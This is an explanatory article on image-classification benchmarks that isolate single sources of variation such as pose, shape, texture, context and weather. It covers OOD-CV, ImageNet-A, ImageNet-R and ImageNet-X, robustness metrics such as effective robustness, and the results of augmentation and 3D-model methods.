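# Photograph benchmarks that test one source of variation at a time: pose, shape, texture, context and weather

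## What a single-factor benchmark measures

An image classifier assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes, such as car, chair or dragonfly. Researchers compare classifiers on benchmarks, which are sets of pictures with known answers. The usual score is accuracy, the percentage of pictures that a model labels correctly. To trace a model's failures to a cause, a single-factor benchmark groups real photographs by the one thing that makes each unusual, such as an odd viewing angle or heavy fog, and reports a separate accuracy for each group.

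Most photographs of cars show a vehicle on its wheels, on a road or in a car park, in daylight and in a plain colour. People easily recognise a car in fog, a car lying on its roof or a car painted all over with zebra stripes, but image classifiers often fail on such pictures. A property that can change in this way without changing the correct label is a *nuisance factor*, or factor for short. *OOD-CV* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2021), the best-known single-factor benchmark, covers five factors: the object's shape, its pose (how it is turned relative to the camera), its texture, its context (the background and surroundings) and the weather. Shape and pose are geometric factors, while texture, context and weather are appearance factors.

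As Zhao and colleagues point out, a picture can only be unusual relative to some set of training pictures. That set is the *reference distribution*. A foggy car, for example, is ordinary for a model trained on pictures from a foggy coast. An *in-distribution test set* holds pictures collected in the same way as the training pictures but kept out of training; papers often write "i.i.d.", for "independent and identically distributed". An *out-of-distribution shift*, or OOD shift, takes the test pictures outside the reference distribution. An overturned car is an OOD shift in pose if no training picture shows a car on its roof, but only a rare case if a few hundred do. A good test picture for pose would also be ordinary in every other respect, with plain paint, clear weather and a road underneath.

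### ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R

Single-factor sets are partly a response to tests that mix the factors. Two of these mixed tests are still widely used, and both take their classes from ImageNet, a photograph collection that has long been the common training and test set for image classifiers. The standard version of ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Adversarial Examples*, built ImageNet-A from pictures that a classifier got wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that a competent model should not mix up, and downloaded pictures of them from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo. Then they ran two versions of ResNet-50, a neural network, on ten crops of each picture. They discarded the picture if either version labelled any crop correctly or gave the right class more than 15% confidence. They also kept at most 15 pictures of each confusion, such as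 Persian cat with lynx, and finally selected clear pictures of single objects by hand. For dragonflies, 81,413 downloads shrank to 8,925 after the network filter, 1,452 after the cap and 80 after the hand selection. The finished set has 7,500 pictures. The researchers estimated human accuracy on it at about 90%. DenseNet-121, a network they had not used for filtering, scored about 2%.

Classifiers get ImageNet-A photographs wrong for many different reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidates and found that networks mistook a hummingbird feeder for a hummingbird and associated wood with nails, which are errors of context. Other errors came from colour and texture, or from applying a category too broadly, as when a network labelled a tricycle a bicycle. Predictions for a swimming alligator changed from frame to frame between cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.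 Nobody recorded what share of ImageNet-A each cause accounts for, and the mixture partly reflects the weaknesses of the one network design used to filter the photographs.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues, 2020) introduced ImageNet-R, which has a more uniform theme. It contains 30,000 renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, embroidery, origami, toys and tattoos. ImageNet's collectors had told their annotators to choose only photographs, so renditions lie well outside the reference distribution of a model trained on ImageNet. ResNet-50 had an error rate of 7.9% on ordinary pictures of these classes and 63.9% on the renditions. The benchmark tests more than texture, since a plush lighthouse, for example, differs from a real one in outline, proportions and surroundings as well as in surface.

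Suppose two models each score 80% on ImageNet-A. One may lose nearly all its points on cluttered backgrounds and the other on odd viewing angles. The first would need more varied scenes and the second more varied viewpoints, but the score doesn't show which remedy to try. In *ImageNet-X*, Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022) criticize ImageNet-A and similar sets for collecting hard examples without revealing why models get them wrong.

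### Foundation models on the aggregate tests

The models of most interest now are foundation models, which developers pretrain on very large general datasets and reuse for many tasks. CLIP and DINOv2 are the standard examples, and *Revisiting Model Stitching in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) briefly describes both. CLIP learned from about 400 million captioned pictures from the web. Training moves the numerical representation of each picture closer to that of its own caption and further from those of other captions. This allows *zero-shot classification*, in which the user writes out the class names and the model picks the one that best matches the picture, with no training on the benchmark. DINOv2 learned from about 142 million pictures without captions or labels, by giving consistent representations to different crops of the same picture. It has no link to words on its own, so researchers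 usually freeze it and train a linear classifier on its output, which is called *linear probing*. *Fine-tuning* instead continues training the model itself on labelled pictures for the task.

These models score close to the maximum on the aggregate tests. In *Perception Encoder* (2025), the largest version of a CLIP-style model reaches 92.6% on ImageNet-A and 96.5% on ImageNet-R, both zero-shot. *DINOv3* (2025) reports linear-probe scores on ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R, respectively, of 81.7% and 81.1% for DINOv2 and 86.9% and 91.1% for DINOv3. Some ImageNet-A labels are wrong. For *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) had one annotator check 200 ImageNet-A pictures without seeing any model's output. Of the 140 that the annotator could decide, 10% had a wrong label, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 16%. That is about the same rate as in ImageNet itself, but some of the strongest models' remaining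 "mistakes" are probably correct answers. A single score cannot separate these label errors from failures caused by pose or background.

A model's accuracy depends heavily on how it was adapted. *The Geometry of Robustness* (2026) reports that ordinary fine-tuning on ImageNet raised a mid-sized CLIP model's ImageNet accuracy from 68.4% to 81.3%, but lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-A from 50.1% to 36.6% and on ImageNet-R from 77.6% to 65.6%. These aggregate scores show that fine-tuning weakened the model in some way, but not whether it became less tolerant of odd poses, strange textures or unfamiliar backgrounds.

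The phrase "out of distribution" is also less clear for foundation models. Hendrycks and colleagues noted that Instagram pictures, which some models of the time used for pretraining, include renditions. A web-scale collection like CLIP's very likely includes them too, and it will also contain foggy cars. A benchmark's reference distribution is usually the training set its builders had in mind, and a foundation model may have trained on many images outside it.

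### Three ways to score a factor

A model's *factor score* for each factor is its accuracy on the test pictures assigned to that factor. Researchers compare this score with the model's ordinary performance in three main ways.

The *accuracy drop* is the in-distribution accuracy minus the factor score, in percentage points. A model that labels 90% of ordinary cars correctly and 75% of cars in fog has a drop of 15 points. The two scores have to cover the same classes. The Perception Encoder model gets 85.4% on ImageNet, seven points below its ImageNet-A score, but these scores aren't directly comparable because ImageNet has 1,000 classes and ImageNet-A has only 200. In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) limited the ordinary test set to the classes in the shifted one.

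The *error ratio*, which Youbi Idrissi and colleagues use, compares error rates:

error ratio = (1 − factor accuracy) / (1 − overall accuracy)

A ratio of 1 means that the factor makes no difference, and a ratio of 2 means that errors are twice as common in pictures with that factor as overall. The ratio also measures how over-represented a factor is among a model's errors. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test pictures show fog, and a model gets 200 of the 1,000 wrong, including 32 of the foggy ones. Its error rate is 32% in fog and 20% overall, which gives a ratio of 1.6. Fog appears in 10% of all the pictures and 16% of the mistakes, which gives the same ratio.

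*Effective robustness* comes from Taori and colleagues, who wanted to separate robustness from plain quality. Better classifiers tend to do better on everything, shifted pictures included, so a high score in fog may only reflect a good model in general. Their solution was to ask how much accuracy a model has on shifted pictures beyond what its ordinary accuracy predicts. They took 78 models trained on ImageNet without any special robustness method, recorded each model's accuracy on an ordinary and on a shifted test set, and fitted a line through the points. Effective robustness is the vertical distance of a new model from that line:

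effective robustness = shifted accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy)

Here β is the prediction from the line. The line is straight on a logit scale, where an accuracy x becomes ln(x) − ln(1 − x), the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. This scale stretches the region near 100%, where each further point is harder to win. Written out, as in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), the prediction satisfies

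logit(β(x)) = w · logit(x) + b

with the slope w and the intercept b taken from the fit. On ImageNet-V2, a re-collection of ImageNet's test set by the original method, the line of Taori and colleagues fitted almost perfectly. Training on smaller random portions of ImageNet lowered a model's accuracy but moved it along the line, leaving effective robustness unchanged. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) treats this as an important property of the measure: more data of the same kind does not lift a model above the line.

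Two hypothetical models show how much the three measures can differ. Model P labels 80% of ordinary cars correctly and 68% of foggy ones. Model Q labels 95% and 85% correctly. For simplicity, the error ratio here uses in-distribution accuracy as the overall accuracy. The fitted line is assumed to have a slope of 1 and an intercept of −ln 2, so fog halves the odds of a correct answer for a typical model. Model P has odds of 4 to 1 on ordinary cars, so the line predicts 2 to 1 in fog, or 66.7%. Model Q has odds of 19 to 1, so the line predicts 9.5 to 1, or 90.5%.

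| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution accuracy | 80% | 95% |
| Accuracy in fog | 68% | 85% |
| Accuracy drop | 12 points | 10 points |
| Error ratio | 32 / 20 = 1.6 | 15 / 5 = 3.0 |
| Accuracy in fog predicted by the line | 66.7% | 90.5% |
| Effective robustness | +1.3 points | −5.5 points |

Model Q is more robust by accuracy drop, while Model P is more robust by error ratio and effective robustness. Model Q is the better choice for recognising cars in fog because it is right far more often. Its few errors are heavily concentrated in fog, though, so foggy pictures are an obvious addition to its training data. Error ratios are most useful for comparing factors within one model. They can mislead when used to compare models, because a very accurate model makes so few errors overall that a small increase produces a large ratio. For example, a model with 99% accuracy overall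 and 97% in fog also has a ratio of 3, although it makes only two more mistakes per hundred pictures in fog.

Effective robustness depends on which models are used to fit the line. If the slope in the example were 0.5 and the intercept 0, the prediction for Model P would stay at 66.7%, but the one for Model Q would fall to 81.3%. Model Q would then be 3.7 points above the line, and the ranking would flip even though neither model had changed. This is a practical concern for foundation models, whose training data differ from those of the baseline models. Some shifts do not follow a single line. On ImageNet-A, Taori and colleagues found a curve that bends at ResNet-50, because that model was used to filter the images. Weaker models scored close to chance, and above that point each extra percentage point on ImageNet brought at least eight on ImageNet-A.

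Wrong labels can also skew the measure. ImageNet-Hard consists largely of pictures that a CLIP model misclassified in all 324 zoomed crops, and Guo found that 32% of the pictures it takes from ImageNet have no correct label. Correcting the labels raised the effective robustness of 22 zero-shot models on the whole set from −3.7 to +2.1 points, but some of the corrections came from AI judges. On the half relabelled by humans, the figure rose from −12.5 to −8.4 and stayed negative, so the change of sign is less certain than the size of the increase.

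The calculation in *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) uses a model's average accuracy over several shifted test sets, so it has the same problem as other aggregate scores. The formula works just as well for a single factor if enough baseline models have scores on it.

### Changing one condition only

All of these measures assume that the foggy pictures differ from the ordinary ones only in fog. If the foggy pictures also show smaller or more distant cars, part of the gap is due to size or distance. A second difference like this is called a *confound*.

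The ideal comparison changes one factor and keeps the others fixed. A photographer takes a picture of a car in clear weather, leaves the car and camera in place, and takes another in fog at the same hour, producing two *paired photographs*. With a hundred such pairs, a researcher can count the cars that a model recognised only in clear weather and those it recognised only in fog. If the counts are twelve and two, fog is the only plausible cause of the net loss of ten cars.

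StreetView StoreFronts, a set of Google Street View pictures of shop fronts compiled by Hendrycks and colleagues, partly isolates individual sources of variation. The training pictures were taken in the United States, Canada and Mexico in 2019, all with one newer camera system. Each test set changes the year, the country or the camera and keeps the other two fixed. Error rates roughly doubled on pictures from France and changed much less with year or camera. But French shop fronts also have different architecture and signs, so changing the country changed several visual features at once.

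For some factors the ideal is out of reach even in principle. A car can be turned over or repainted, but a car with a different shape is a different car. Control also has a price. Zhao and colleagues object that laboratory recordings cover only a limited number of objects, and that their results may not carry over to the world outside. Researchers have approached the ideal in five ways, which strike this balance differently:

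- searching the web for photographs that are unusual in one factor, as for OOD-CV;
- labelling existing photographs afterwards with the factors that set each one apart;
- staging photographs, with control over the object, its position or the camera settings;
- returning along the same route to photograph the same places in different weather;
- rendering or generating pictures, where software can change one property and hold the others fixed.

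## Web photographs collected for one factor each: OOD-CV

Zhao and colleagues published OOD-CV in 2022, having first called it ROBIN. They searched the web for an object's name plus a word chosen to find unusual examples, then sorted and annotated the results by hand. *OOD-CV-v2* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) tripled the number of web photographs and added a sixth factor, occlusion, in which something hides part of the object.

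### From search terms to test pictures

The reference distribution is PASCAL3D+, a collection of photographs from two older datasets, Pascal VOC and ImageNet. It covers twelve classes of rigid, man-made objects and labels each object with its class, a bounding box and its 3D pose. Zhao and colleagues kept ten of the classes: aeroplane, bicycle, boat, bus, car, chair, dining table, motorbike, sofa and train. They dropped bottles and televisions because they could not find enough unusual pictures of them for every factor.

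The search terms paired a class with an attribute, as in "car+hotdog" or "motorbike+batman". The researchers used Google for the first version and added Chinese search terms and Baidu for version 2. They then went through the results by hand and discarded pictures with nothing unusual about them and pictures with several unusual factors at once, such as a strangely shaped object in a strange place. They sorted the remaining pictures by factor.

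Three annotators also removed PASCAL3D+ training pictures that looked too much like the test pictures. Otherwise, a test picture of a bus in snow might have been rare in the training distribution rather than outside it.

PASCAL3D+ already has labels for pose and shape, so for these two factors the researchers also biased the training set so that its poses and shapes do not overlap with those in the test set. They then added web pictures to the test set. An "unusual" pose in OOD-CV is therefore one that the training set lacks, and it may look ordinary to a person. For example, if the training set held only front and side views of buses, a rear view would count as an OOD shift in pose.

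In the last step, annotators drew a box around each object, chose the PASCAL3D+ computer (CAD) model that most resembled it, and marked several matching points to align the model with the picture. At least two other people checked each result. Each picture took about 15 minutes, or about 2,000 hours in total for version 2. The method works best for ordinary objects. The collection is unlikely to include a CAD model that matches a car built like a hot dog, so the annotated pose of such a car is probably less exact than that of a saloon.

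The table shows how many new pictures each version has.

| Factor | 2022 version | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 563 | 2,250 |
| Pose | 517 | 1,426 |
| Texture | 535 | 1,382 |
| Context | 444 | 1,643 |
| Weather | 573 | 1,282 |
| Total | 2,632 | 7,983 |

Version 2 also has 5,779 composite pictures that test occlusion. The researchers cut people, animals and plants out of COCO, another photograph collection, and pasted them over PASCAL3D+ pictures, hiding 40 to 60% of the object and 20 to 40% of the background. Scores on these composites belong with the evidence from synthetic images, so the comparisons below mostly leave them out.

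### What the factor groups do not share

The factor groups contain different mixtures of classes. The 2022 version has no weather pictures of chairs, dining tables or sofas, so its weather score covers seven classes while its shape score covers ten. Version 2 adds weather pictures of these classes, but only 54 of chairs, 15 of dining tables and 12 of sofas. Its in-distribution test set is 52% trains, buses and boats, whereas 43% of its texture pictures show chairs or dining tables. If furniture is harder to classify than vehicles, some of the drop in accuracy on the texture pictures comes from the difference in classes, not texture. Averaging accuracy over classes rather than over pictures would remove most of this effect, except where a class is missing.

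Pretraining also makes the reference distribution harder to define. In version 2, the researchers fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained classifiers on the benchmark's 8,532 training pictures. ImageNet contains many more views and shapes of cars and chairs than those pictures do, and PASCAL3D+ takes some of its pictures from ImageNet. A pose that is missing from the benchmark's training set may therefore have appeared in the classifier's pretraining data. The pose-estimation models, however, started from random weights and were trained only on the benchmark's training pictures.

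Two other collections of web photographs, FOCUS (by Kattakinda and Feizi) and NICO++, group their pictures by the object's setting, so they cover context in a broad sense and have no separate groups for pose or shape. *NICO Towards Better Benchmarking for Domain Generalization* (2023) addresses *domain generalization*, the problem of training on some groups of pictures, called domains, and performing well on others. Researchers in that field usually train on all domains but one and test on the remaining one, because older datasets had few domains. NICO++ is meant to allow testing on several domains at once, which is a good way to find out whether a training method copes with new settings in general. OOD-CV is better suited to diagnosis, because its training set stays close to ordinary photographs and each test group represents a change in one named factor.

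### The 2022 scores

Zhao and colleagues tested classification, object detection and 3D pose estimation. Their main classification model was ResNet-50, and the table gives its 2022 results. The denominator of the error ratio here is the in-distribution error rate.

| Test pictures | Accuracy | Accuracy drop | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 85.2% | | |
| Shape | 73.2% | 12.0 points | 1.8 |
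| Pose | 73.8% | 11.4 points | 1.8 |
| Texture | 76.2% | 9.0 points | 1.6 |
| Context | 78.7% | 6.5 points | 1.4 |
| Weather | 69.2% | 16.0 points | 2.1 |

Each group has around 500 pictures, so each score has a 95% margin of error of nearly four points either way. The difference between shape and pose is therefore too small to distinguish from chance, while the difference between weather and context is too large to be explained by sampling. The order changed with the larger picture set of version 2, where context became the hardest of these five factors for the same network and pose the easiest.

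In object detection, the model has to draw a box around each object in a picture and name it. The usual score is *mean average precision*, or mAP, which rewards a detector for finding many objects with few false alarms. The detector Faster R-CNN lost 37 points on unusual contexts in 2022, its largest drop on any factor. In version 2, where all the detection scores are much lower, it lost 13.6 points on context, falling from 40.6 to 27.0. Only pasted occlusions caused a larger drop.

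Context mattered much less in classification than in detection, largely because the researchers cropped each picture to the object's bounding box before giving it to the classifier, which removed most of the surroundings. A detector gets the whole scene and has to locate the object in it. If it has learned to look for boats on water, it can easily miss a boat in a car park. The small drop for classification therefore doesn't show that classifiers ignore backgrounds, and the drop could be much larger on uncropped pictures.

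In 3D pose estimation, the model predicts the three angles that describe how the object is turned. The error is the angle of the single rotation that would carry the predicted orientation into the true one:

error = ‖log(Rₚᵀ Rₜ)‖ / √2

Here Rₚ and Rₜ are the rotation matrices of the predicted and true pose, log is the matrix logarithm, and the bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. A prediction counts as correct if the error is below π/6, or 30 degrees. The baseline, Res50-Specific, is a ResNet-50 that treats the task as classification by dividing the range of angles into bins and predicting a bin.

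This baseline scored 62.4% in distribution. Its score fell most on the geometric factors, to 43.5% on shape and 45.2% on pose, compared with 49.5% to 51.4% on texture, context and weather. An unusual pose changes the correct answer in this task, so pose is not really a nuisance factor. If the training set has no pictures in some range of angles, the network never gets an example of the bins it would have to predict. Unusual shapes cause trouble for a related reason, since the network has to estimate the angle from the object's outline and proportions, which have changed.

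### Training on altered pictures

*Data augmentation*, a common remedy for fragile models, means altering the training pictures to make them more varied. In 2022 Zhao and colleagues tried three forms. Style transfer repaints pictures with the textures of artworks. AugMix blends each picture with heavily altered copies of itself. Adversarial training adds the small pixel changes that most mislead the model. Adversarial training helped detectors less than style transfer did. For version 2 they replaced adversarial training with PixMix, another mixing method.

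The score changes below are in points and come from the version 2 results. The baselines are ResNet-50 for classification, Faster R-CNN for detection and Res50-Specific for pose estimation.

| Task and method | In-distribution | Shape | Pose | Texture | Context | Weather |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, style transfer | −2.7 | −3.1 | −0.5 | +0.7 | −1.7 | −1.7 |
| Classification, AugMix | +0.6 | +0.2 | +0.1 | −0.5 | +1.7 | +3.0 |
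| Classification, PixMix | +1.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +4.1 |
| Detection, style transfer | +1.3 | +1.5 | +1.2 | +3.4 | +4.1 | +5.1 |
| Detection, PixMix | +1.4 | +2.5 | +2.0 | +3.4 | +4.3 | +6.4 |
| Pose estimation, style transfer | +0.7 | −1.7 | −0.5 | +4.4 | +3.5 | +4.3 |
| Pose estimation, AugMix | +2.4 | +0.6 | −0.4 | +5.3 | +3.9 | +6.1 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that augmentation helps with appearance factors and slightly reduces performance on geometric ones. Their results support the first claim fairly well, particularly for weather, although style transfer made the classifier worse on weather and context as well as on ordinary pictures. The second claim is too strong, because both methods improved the detector on shape and pose, though by less than on the appearance factors, and AugMix and PixMix left the classifier's geometric scores almost unchanged. In pose estimation,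 the changes on the pose factor are well within the variation between training runs, which had a standard deviation of more than two points.

They attribute the pattern to these methods changing colours and surfaces but leaving the object's outline and orientation mostly as they were. For example, a car repainted in the style of Van Gogh keeps its shape and pose. An average over the five factors would have shown a modest gain and hidden that nearly all of it came from appearance.

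### Convolutional networks and transformers

In 2022 researchers were also debating whether *transformers* are more robust than convolutional networks such as ResNet-50. Transformers let every part of a picture influence every other part, while convolutional networks first combine information within small neighbourhoods of pixels. Zhao and colleagues replaced ResNet-50 with Swin-T, a transformer of similar size, in all three tasks and trained each model five times. Swin-T did slightly better on ordinary pictures in classification, but its scores fell about as much as ResNet-50's under each shift, and the remaining differences were within the margin of error.

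Network size made little difference either. In version 2, the small network MobileNetV3 scored 4.4 points below ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures, but its drops on shape, pose, texture and context were within one point of ResNet-50's. Its drop was clearly larger only on weather, at 14.8 points against ResNet-50's 12.4.

The finding about transformers has not held everywhere. *NOVUM* (2023) gives an average OOD-CV classification accuracy of 64.2% for Swin-T and 51.4% for ResNet-50, although both score above 99% on ordinary PASCAL3D+ pictures. Its training differed from that of Zhao and colleagues, as all the networks learned to predict class and pose together, for 200 passes through the data. The comparison by Zhao and colleagues therefore shows that a transformer brings no automatic advantage on these factors, but not that the two designs are equally robust under all kinds of training.

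### Models that contain a 3D object

Augmentation of this kind did little for shape and pose, so Zhao and colleagues also tested a model with built-in geometry. Wang, Kortylewski and Yuille (2021), in *NeMo*, had proposed a pose estimator that searches for the orientation in which a 3D model best explains the picture. It works as follows:

1. A convolutional network turns the picture into a *feature map*, a grid in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing one region of the picture.
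2. For each class, NeMo has a mesh, a surface made of connected points. Each point stores the features that the network typically produces for that part of the object, such as a front tyre.
3. From a guessed pose, the program projects the mesh into the picture and obtains the feature map that the object should produce in that pose.
4. It compares the predicted map with the actual one, and adjusts the pose step by step to reduce the difference.

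In its simplest form the quantity to minimise is

error(m) = Σ ‖fᵢ − θᵢ‖² + Σ ‖fⱼ − β‖²

where m is the pose. The first sum runs over the cells i that the projected mesh covers, with fᵢ the actual features there and θᵢ the features stored at the matching mesh point. The second sum runs over the remaining cells j, which the program compares with a typical background feature β. For the search to work, a front tyre must not look like a back tyre to the network. Wang and colleagues therefore trained the network to give different features to different parts of the object, and to the object and its background.

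This should help with an unseen pose because the program does not have to learn what rotation does. A network that picks an angle bin needs training pictures for every bin, whereas NeMo needs only enough pictures to learn to recognise the parts, and ordinary projection then gives their arrangement from any angle. Exact shape also matters little, since the method still worked well when Wang and colleagues replaced the detailed mesh with a plain box. A car of unusual build therefore need not make it fail. But if no training picture shows the underside of a car, the mesh has no useful features there for a car lying on its roof.

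The OOD-CV results mostly fit this account.

| Pose estimation accuracy | Res50-Specific | NeMo |
|---|---|---|
| In-distribution | 62.4% | 66.7% |
| Shape | 43.5% | 51.7% |
| Pose | 45.2% | 56.9% |
| Texture | 51.4% | 52.6% |
| Context | 50.8% | 51.3% |
| Weather | 49.5% | 49.8% |

NeMo beat the baseline by 8.2 points on shape and 11.7 on pose, but by very little on the appearance factors. Its accuracy dropped more than the baseline's on those factors, by 16.9 points against 12.9 on weather, because it started from a higher score. Training NeMo with AugMix raised its weather score from 49.8% to 56.7% while keeping its advantage on shape and pose. Zhao and colleagues infer that researchers can work on the two groups of factors separately and combine the remedies. These scores come from version 2, but several are identical to those of 2022 even though the test set had tripled, so they may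 well describe the smaller set.

Later comparisons are less favourable to NeMo. On pose estimation averaged over OOD-CV, *NOVUM* reports 51.6% for NeMo and 51.8% for a ResNet-50 that also chooses among angle bins. NeMo's average is close to the one Zhao and colleagues found, but the ResNet-50's is nearly four points higher than theirs. One likely reason is that the ResNet-50's training pictures had been shifted, rescaled, rotated and flipped. Rotating or flipping a picture changes the apparent pose of the object, whereas style transfer changes only colours and textures. NeMo still led under a stricter limit of 10 degrees, with 21.9% against 18.0%, so its 3D model seems to help with precision.

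Version 2 also has a harder task, 6D pose estimation, in which the model must find the object's position as well as its orientation. C2F-NF, a system with 3D features, scored 58.7% on ordinary pictures and 15.9% on unusual poses, compared with 52.4% and 14.6% for a version of Faster R-CNN. On unusual shapes, C2F-NF scored slightly lower, at 39.4% against 40.0%. Wang and colleagues' experiments assumed that the object's centre and size were known, which removes one of the difficulties of an odd viewpoint. The benefit of 3D models for geometric factors is therefore well supported when the object has already been located, but doubtful otherwise.

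3D models may help classifiers handle changes in context and weather as well as geometry. RCNet, which Zhao and colleagues describe in an appendix to version 2, fits a box-shaped mesh for every class and chooses the class whose mesh gives the smallest error. To save time, it uses an ordinary classifier's answer when that classifier is at least 95% confident. In a test that required both the right class and a pose within 30 degrees, RCNet succeeded on 50.2% of the pictures with unusual contexts and 55.3% of those with unusual weather, compared with 15.5% and 23.4% for ResNet-50.

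NOVUM, RCNet's successor, represents each class by about 1,100 small 3D blobs on the surface of a box, each with its own features. It classifies a picture by matching every cell of the feature map to the most similar blob of each class, or to the background, and adding up the similarities. Its average accuracy on OOD-CV was 85.2%, compared with 64.2% for Swin-T. NOVUM uses geometry to learn the features but not to classify, so part of this advantage probably comes from recognising objects by their parts. A classifier that recognises wheels may be able to identify a car against an unusual background as well as from an unusual angle.

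### Whether combined shifts amplify each other

Zhao and colleagues also collected pictures with two unusual factors, one of geometry and one of appearance, such as an object in an unusual pose and unusual weather. They report that the two shifts amplify each other in all three tasks, which would mean that the combined drop in performance is larger than expected from the two separate drops.

The simplest expectation is that two factors together lower the score by the sum of their separate losses. In 2022, ResNet-50 lost 9.0 points on texture and 12.0 on shape, which predicts a score of 64.2% for both together. It scored 62.8%, 1.4 points lower. For weather with pose, the sum predicts 57.8%, but the model scored 49.8%, 8.0 points lower.

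Adding percentage points is not a neutral way to combine the effects of two shifts, however. As with effective robustness, it can make more sense to use the odds of a correct answer. Suppose each shift multiplies these odds by a fixed amount, whatever else is unusual about the picture. In 2022, unusual texture reduced the odds from 5.76 to 3.20, multiplying them by 0.56, and unusual shape multiplied them by 0.47. Both together should then leave odds of about 1.52, or an accuracy of 60.3%. By this measure, the two shifts together reduced performance slightly less than expected.

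The table applies both calculations to the classification scores.

| Version and pair of factors | Predicted by adding drops | Predicted by multiplying odds | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, texture and shape | 64.2% | 60.3% | 62.8% |
| 2022, context and pose | 67.3% | 64.4% | 60.7% |
| 2022, weather and pose | 57.8% | 52.4% | 49.8% |
| Version 2, texture and shape | 52.4% | 46.8% | 45.7% |
| Version 2, context and shape | 49.9% | 44.0% | 44.0% |
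| Version 2, weather and shape | 56.3% | 51.4% | 48.3% |
| Version 2, texture and pose | 59.8% | 56.0% | 47.1% |
| Version 2, context and pose | 57.3% | 53.3% | 43.5% |
| Version 2, weather and pose | 63.7% | 60.5% | 51.4% |

In version 2, every pair that includes pose falls about nine or ten points below the odds prediction, while the pairs with shape come within about three points of it. So amplification in classification comes mainly from pose, which is a little surprising because pose on its own was the mildest factor in version 2. A classifier may compensate for an unusual viewpoint as long as colours, surfaces and surroundings are familiar, but fail once these change too.

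The other two tasks do not share this pattern. In detection, combining factors greatly amplifies the drop. Faster R-CNN lost 6.0 points on texture and 5.7 on shape in version 2, but 30.0 points on both together, falling from 40.6 to 10.6. Pose estimation shows hardly any amplification. Adding the separate drops predicts a score of 32.5% for texture with shape, and the measured score was 33.1%. None of the six photographic pairs in that task scored more than 4.2 points below the prediction. The claim that the effect holds across all three tasks is therefore wrong for pose estimation, even by the simple sum.

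The pictures with two unusual factors are also different photographs from those with one. An overturned car in the snow has probably been in an accident, and may be damaged, half buried or surrounded by rescuers. These differences could explain some of the apparent amplification. To rule them out, a researcher would need photographs of the same car upright and overturned, each with and without snow.

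### How researchers use OOD-CV now

Researchers still use OOD-CV to test new methods, but often reduce it to a single average. *Interpretable 3D Neural Object Volumes for Robust Conceptual Reasoning* (2025) introduces CAVE, which builds on NOVUM and explains each decision by pointing to parts of the object. CAVE scored 81.4% on OOD-CV, second to 83.6% for a method that uses CLIP to link its decisions to concepts named in words. Each score covers all five factors, so the comparison does not show on which factors the two methods differ.

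Even the averages are hard to compare between papers. ResNet-50 scored 51.4% in the NOVUM experiments and 73.4% in the CAVE experiments, and its five factor scores from 2022 average 74.2%. The CAVE experiments used PASCAL3D+'s own training set, which includes the pictures that Zhao and colleagues had removed for resembling the test set and was not filtered to exclude certain poses and shapes. A model may therefore have been trained on objects much like those in the test, so the 73.4% score does not measure the same shift as the original benchmark. NOVUM's score changed far less, from 85.2% in its own paper to 82.8% in the CAVE experiments.

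The individual factor groups remain useful as a source of real photographs. *CNS-Bench* (2025) compares the weather photographs with generated images. A ResNet-50 did worse on the photographs, which suggests that more than the weather is unusual in them.

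## Factor labels added to existing photographs: ImageNet-X and similar sets

Labelling existing pictures takes less work than searching for unusual ones, so it can cover far more than the ten classes of OOD-CV. For ImageNet-X, Youbi Idrissi and colleagues labelled 12,000 random training pictures from ImageNet and all 50,000 pictures in its validation set, which most researchers use as a test set. The validation set is in-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet, so the labels describe differences among fairly ordinary photographs, and most of these differences are not OOD shifts.

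### From prototypes to a top factor

Annotators compared each picture with three *prototypes* of the same class, because it is hard to say what is unusual about a picture seen on its own. The prototypes were the pictures that a ResNet-50 had classified correctly with the highest confidence. Annotators ticked any of sixteen factors in which the picture differed from the prototypes, then described the difference in a short text and in a word or two. One annotator wrote "cow in water at the beach" and then "beach, far-away". One trained person annotated each picture, after several reviewers had checked the quality of the work on a sample.

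Annotators ticked pose for 80% of the validation pictures and background for 71%, since two photographs rarely share either. To find the main difference for each picture, the researchers used a language model that represents the meaning of words as lists of numbers, and chose the ticked factor closest in meaning to the annotator's text. They called this the *top factor*, and most of their analysis uses only top factors.

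| Factor | Difference from the prototypes | Pictures ticked | Pictures with this top factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | Object turned differently or elsewhere in the picture | 39,862 | 15,031 |
| Background | Different surroundings | 35,467 | 14,743 |
| Pattern | Different markings, such as stripes | 15,401 | 5,938 |
| Colour | Different colour | 12,995 | 6,138 |
| Subcategory | Different type or breed, such as a minivan among cars | 3,606 | 586 |
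| Smaller | Object fills little of the picture | 2,866 | 1,449 |
| Shape | Different shape | 1,889 | 675 |
| Multiple objects | Another prominent object | 1,837 | 41 |
| Partial view | Object cut off by the edge of the picture | 1,504 | 640 |
| Texture | Different surface, such as a shorn sheep | 878 | 283 |
| Style | Different kind of picture, such as a sketch | 574 | 44 |
| Darker | Darker lighting | 515 | 123 |
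| Larger | Object dominates the picture | 390 | 151 |
| Object blocking | Another object in front | 219 | 80 |
| Person blocking | A person or hand in front | 105 | 60 |
| Brighter | Brighter lighting | 95 | 45 |

The choice of prototypes affects what counts as a difference. If the three pictures of a dog breed all show the face from the front, annotators will tick pose for every side view, however common side views are in the training set. The prototypes are easy to classify for more than one network, as 115 more accurate models classified 99.4% of them correctly on average, but they are not necessarily typical of their class.

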